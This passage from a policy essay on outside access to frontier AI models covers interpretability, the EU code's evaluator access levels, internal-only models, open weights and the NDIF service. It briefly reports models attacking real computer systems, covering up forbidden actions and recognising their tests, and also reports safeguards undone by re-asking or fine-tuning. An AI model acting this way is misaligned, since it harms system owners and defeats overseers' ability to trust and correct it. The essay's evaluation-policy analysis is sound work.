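The 2023 study's doubts about interpretability are its most outdated part. By the end of 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability methods in its safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the company's interpretability team has used them to investigate why its models misbehaved, including cases in which the models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

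Lindsey also argues for looking inside because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, a reason that hardly came up in 2023. Evaluators have learnt a lot from reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Black-box evaluators may therefore learn less from each new generation, even if developers show them everything the model writes.

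Still, the doubters of 2023 were partly right. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to fully explain how a model works to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic now runs monitors based on its interpretability tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

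Most of this progress has benefited the companies' own staff. Apollo worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised its tests but could not examine the model's internals, whereas Anthropic's interpretability researchers could use them to study the model's awareness of being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's change of direction, cites that study as an influential example.

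### What the EU Code asks for

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping people make weapons or by escaping human control.

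Companies that sign promise to have independent outsiders evaluate such models. They are exempt from this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. They must give evaluators "adequate access", which includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which would help with the secrecy problem that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne described.

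The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate amount of time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed rule. After release, companies must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, and they can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code defines "appropriate" as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns those three standards into three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

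| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, versions without safeguards, snapshots from training | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, summary of internal tests, description of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Log-probabilities, sampling control, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, responses of safety filters | Detailed test methods and settings | Significant jumps in ability |
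| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, full access to safety filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | Very large jumps, or when the release decision depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues set a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and a longer one for AL3. They think companies could provide AL2 today without much risk. AL2 resembles the research API proposed in 2023, so on this reading that proposal has become the middle option for evaluators.

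Not everyone reads the Code this way. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight companies' external testing, lists activations and gradients as ordinary examples of adequate access. Charnock and colleagues put both in the top level because evaluators hadn't yet used them on closed models. That placement follows from the Code's definition of best practice as what the companies themselves accept as the best available method. But under that definition, if companies all refuse to show evaluators a model's internals, their refusal helps keep that access out of the normal standard.

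AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is also flexible. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the standard calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, and it recommends letting evaluators fine-tune a model if its users can. It does not specify when a test needs more access than that.

### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the Code came out. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had about a week to test it, roughly a quarter of the period in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with so little time usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also found that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

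Some access had gone beyond plain prompting. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, the scores the filters produced, and details of how the filters worked, which helped the institutes look for weaknesses. This was grey-box access that revealed little about the model itself.

METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, according to a reader's comment on Cleo Nardo's forum post *Model access for third-parties* (2026). Evaluators learn more about what a model can do when they test it without guardrails, but Charnock and colleagues would still count this as black-box access. According to another comment on the post, Apollo had no version of Claude Fable without the filters that block some AI research. A METR employee wrote in the comments that always working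 under such filters would seriously hinder METR's measurements.

Access to unpublished information changed an outside evaluator's judgement in October 2026. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But reading examples left out of the public version was enough to make METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

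### Models that outsiders never see

In a July 2026 post, Nardo describes the more basic problem that a company's staff may have much better models than anyone outside. Nardo lists five possible causes, from most to least serious: the company may never release its best models, release them late, add safeguards that hamper outsiders' work, charge too much or limit use, or keep fine-tuning and similar tools to itself.

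The post is mainly about using AI to speed up research. Nardo illustrates how much delay matters with a forecast in which, by February 2029, the best internal model makes software research 84 times faster, while a model three months older makes it 9 times faster. The numbers are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap for most outside groups.

One reader of the post distinguishes between using a model and studying it. Researchers who want to study models care more about fine-tuning and access to internals, which the reader considers about as important as access for using them. Delayed access may be enough for someone developing a general method for detecting deception, who can work with last year's model, but someone who wants to know whether a particular new model is deceptive needs that model.

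The same reader is fairly optimistic about fine-tuning, because companies will increasingly want to protect their models from their own employees, and the secure interfaces they build for this would make it easier to give outsiders access.

By November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It also reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Code's promise of free access after release wouldn't help evaluators with internal models, because it covers only models on the market.

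In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. The plan doesn't specify whether they could run their own tests on a model's weights and activations.

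## The case for publishing model weights

A researcher who has downloaded a model's weights can look inside it without a research API or the developer's agreement. The weights provide fifteen of the nineteen forms of access that Bucknall and Trager listed, including all those under sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting and modifying. The commercial APIs of 2023 offered five.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the benefits of open-weight models to a few properties. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it on their own hardware, and the developer can't monitor its use or take it back. The developer also can't alter a downloaded copy, so other researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model. Safety measures on closed models rule out some research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour,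 including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. And a developer who dislikes a critic's findings can't revoke access if the critic already has the weights.

Government testers see some of the same advantages. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model once people are using it, and that some of the institute's safety research requires weights. Open-weight models are also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a run of 100 million tokens in a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For evaluators who need thousands of samples, the difference in price can determine whether they can afford a study.

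Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a broader argument about ownership. Its introduction describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that "none of them asked permission." These people build and use tools, but the point about permission also applies to a researcher whom a developer regards as a nuisance.

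### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include the training data, snapshots from earlier in training, or related models for comparison. Researchers can learn a model's size and architecture from its weights, but not how the developer trained it. A developer can publish all of this too, as a Swiss public consortium did with the data and training code of its national model, but this is unusual. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

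To find out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, a researcher has to compare the model with the data. Even a benchmark score is hard to interpret if the test questions might have been in the training set. Weights alone also would not have let janus determine whether OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning.

Some researchers study pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They gain little from a finished model, whether they download it or use it through an API, because they need to train their own models.

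### Release can't be undone

Developers can't take back published weights, which protects critics but also anyone with a copy who means harm. Shevlane considers this a serious problem because developers can't reliably predict a technology's effects before releasing it. Those effects depend on later changes, such as what other technologies people can combine it with and how many people want to misuse it.

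He also points out that users can train away a model's safeguards. Anyone with the weights can also try to teach the model an ability that its developer deliberately kept out. Shevlane described several techniques for protecting a model that runs on other people's computers. One adds weights that make the model so sensitive that any fine-tuning ruins it, and another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. He still called protecting such a model an uphill struggle, and later evidence supports him. Che and colleagues, for example, easily undid unlearning by fine-tuning. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of UK AISI's cyber tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

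Kapoor and colleagues accepted that release is irreversible but asked how much harm it adds. They called this the marginal risk, meaning the increase in misuse beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse and concluded that most existing studies hadn't measured it. They thought it was low in some cases, including the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because defenders had long experience with similar tools.

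More recent evidence weakens that reassurance about cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Closed models may be better at this, but their developers can watch for it and ban the user. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. It also found that people who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

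Shevlane's objection is therefore strong for models near the frontier and much weaker for the small or old ones that researchers often study. Nobody can recall those either, but a mistaken decision to release them does less harm.

### Freedom to use a model and a say over its use

Critics of structured access say it concentrates power in developers, who may have commercial reasons for refusing access and don't have to justify their decisions. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights wouldn't give anyone else that power. He uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between the freedom to act and power over what others do. He argues that publication gives everyone the freedom to use the model but no say over how others use it, and that it undermines any attempt to set common rules.

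On this view, "democratizing" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting them decide together how others may use it, and these aims can conflict. Kapoor and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that people who adapt a model can decide for themselves what behaviour is acceptable. In Shevlane's terms, this is a freedom, because each person decides only for their own copy.

Shevlane also doubts that wide availability helps the weak most. Making handcuffs easier to buy doesn't give more people the power to arrest, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

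This is a good answer to anyone who thinks publication would give the public control of AI, but a much weaker one to a researcher whom the developer has refused access. That researcher wants to study the model, not to govern how others use it, and so lacks exactly the freedom Shevlane describes. He proposes that governments require some minimum of outside access, or that independent bodies set the standards. Either could work, but until such rules exist the developer's refusal is final. The EU's code of practice partly provides such rules for external evaluators, but not for researchers in general.

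Publishing weights doesn't entirely remove the need for permission, because the developer still chooses whether to publish. If OpenAI refuses a researcher deeper access to GPT-6 Astra, the published weights of the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot, help only if the project can use Kimi instead.

Bucknall and Trager take it as given that companies mostly keep their best models closed, which they say limits misuse and gives governments time to prepare. They ask how to make up for what researchers lose, and don't settle whether developers should publish weights. They reviewed 66 papers and conducted twelve interviews, but didn't measure how much harm closed release prevents. Their study can support a research API for models that are closed anyway, but it is not evidence that a developer should close a model. A third of the papers relied on open-weight models alone, so closing those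 models would have hindered that research.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Seven of the twelve interviewees brought up "emergent" abilities, which appear in large models but not in smaller ones. By 2023 researchers had documented more than 100, including adding three-digit numbers and solving some linguistic puzzles.

One interviewee wanted to study how models handle variable binding internally. In this task, the user tells a model that X stands for sunflowers and Y for something else, then keeps talking about X and Y, and the model has to keep track of which is which. The interviewee said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this easily, while large open-weight models such as GPT-Neo 20B struggled. There is little point in looking for the mechanism in a model that can't do the task, and the models that could do it were closed.

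Another interviewee was studying whether models can improve by using feedback that language models write. This worked only in models larger than any open-weight model at the time, but the researcher could use OpenAI's API. Bucknall and Trager note that much research on emergent abilities looks only at behaviour and so needs only modest access. Researchers who wanted to study the mechanisms were the ones who lacked the access they needed.

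Variable binding is unlikely to be an obstacle now. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, on which the first version of GPT-4 gets 126. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, gets 152, slightly more than GPT-5. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, gets 158, so researchers who study mechanisms may have the same difficulty with newer abilities.

How long researchers have to wait for an open-weight model to match the best closed one depends on how one measures the lag. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7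 months behind on cyber*, used an index of cyber abilities, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the lag in days for individual models.

| Source, 2026 | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
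| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Barry, October | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Consistent with this, *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. The estimates also leave out models that companies keep for themselves.

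A delay of this length hardly matters for research on general methods or on how language models store facts, but it matters a great deal for research on new abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. Outside researchers had no equivalent open-weight model in which to study what had changed, and UK AISI declined to predict whether later open-weight models would match the jump.

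Shortening the lag wouldn't help researchers answer questions about a particular closed model, because an open-weight model with the same benchmark scores was trained differently.

Researchers want open-weight models to catch up with closed ones quickly, but security teams want a longer lag. UK AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same cyber abilities become available without safeguards.

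### Studying internals from a distance

Many interpretability researchers don't use the best open-weight models available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models existed for part of that time, so lack of permission can't fully explain this. Cost and engineering are probably part of the reason, because running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, spread over several machines.

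The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to remove that obstacle. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers experiment on the models remotely. Northeastern University leads the project with a $9 million grant from the US National Science Foundation (Northeastern University, 2024). Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, present it as a response to Bucknall and Trager's call for structured access.

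A researcher writes an experiment with a tool called NNsight. Before anything runs, NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations that specifies which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them and where in the model to put the results. The graph can't contain loops, so a change at one step can't depend on a value the model computes later. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, whose computers carry out the operations while the model runs and return only the values the researcher asked to save. In one demonstration, three lines of code set three neurons in a small Llama model to a fixed value, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth".

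Many people can share one loaded copy of a model on NDIF because each experiment changes only its own run. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also let researchers inspect models remotely, but it ran whatever code they wrote, so each user needed a separate copy. Sharing saves time as well as money. In tests on models with 3 billion parameters or more, using NDIF was faster than loading the model onto a research cluster because the model was already loaded.

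One of Bucknall's interviewees said in 2023 that interpretability required full access to a model's code and that nobody could yet provide this through an API. NDIF has largely solved the practical part of this problem. Researchers can use NNsight to read and change activations, compute gradients, update weights and train small additional models. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight can express any experiment that researchers could write with the usual hooks in PyTorch, the standard software for such work.

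NDIF doesn't show that a company could offer all this and keep its weights secret. NDIF describes NNsight as a way to probe a model "without taking custody of the weights", but anyone can download the weights of the models it hosts, so users have no reason to steal them. With a closed model, saved activations could reveal the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to adopt the system and say they could do so while protecting their weights, but haven't demonstrated this on a closed model. A company would have to restrict what each experiment can return. The graph format might help, since a developer could check a list of known operations more easily than an arbitrary program, but some legitimate experiments would still look much like attempts to steal the weights.

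The service also depends on what developers have published. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from 2024, and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20B. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other models, including training snapshots where these exist. If a developer requires approval to download a model, researchers need the same approval to use it on NDIF.

The central host that Shevlane imagined, which he called "GitHub for structured access", would go further. It would apply common standards to every developer's models, monitor compliance, and serve academic laboratories that can't afford to build a secure interface. NDIF already hosts several developers' models on shared infrastructure, but it has no closed models and no body that could overrule a developer's refusal. Such a body would be the most valuable part of a central host for a researcher whom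 a company has turned away. But companies would first have to entrust their weights to an outsider, which would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.
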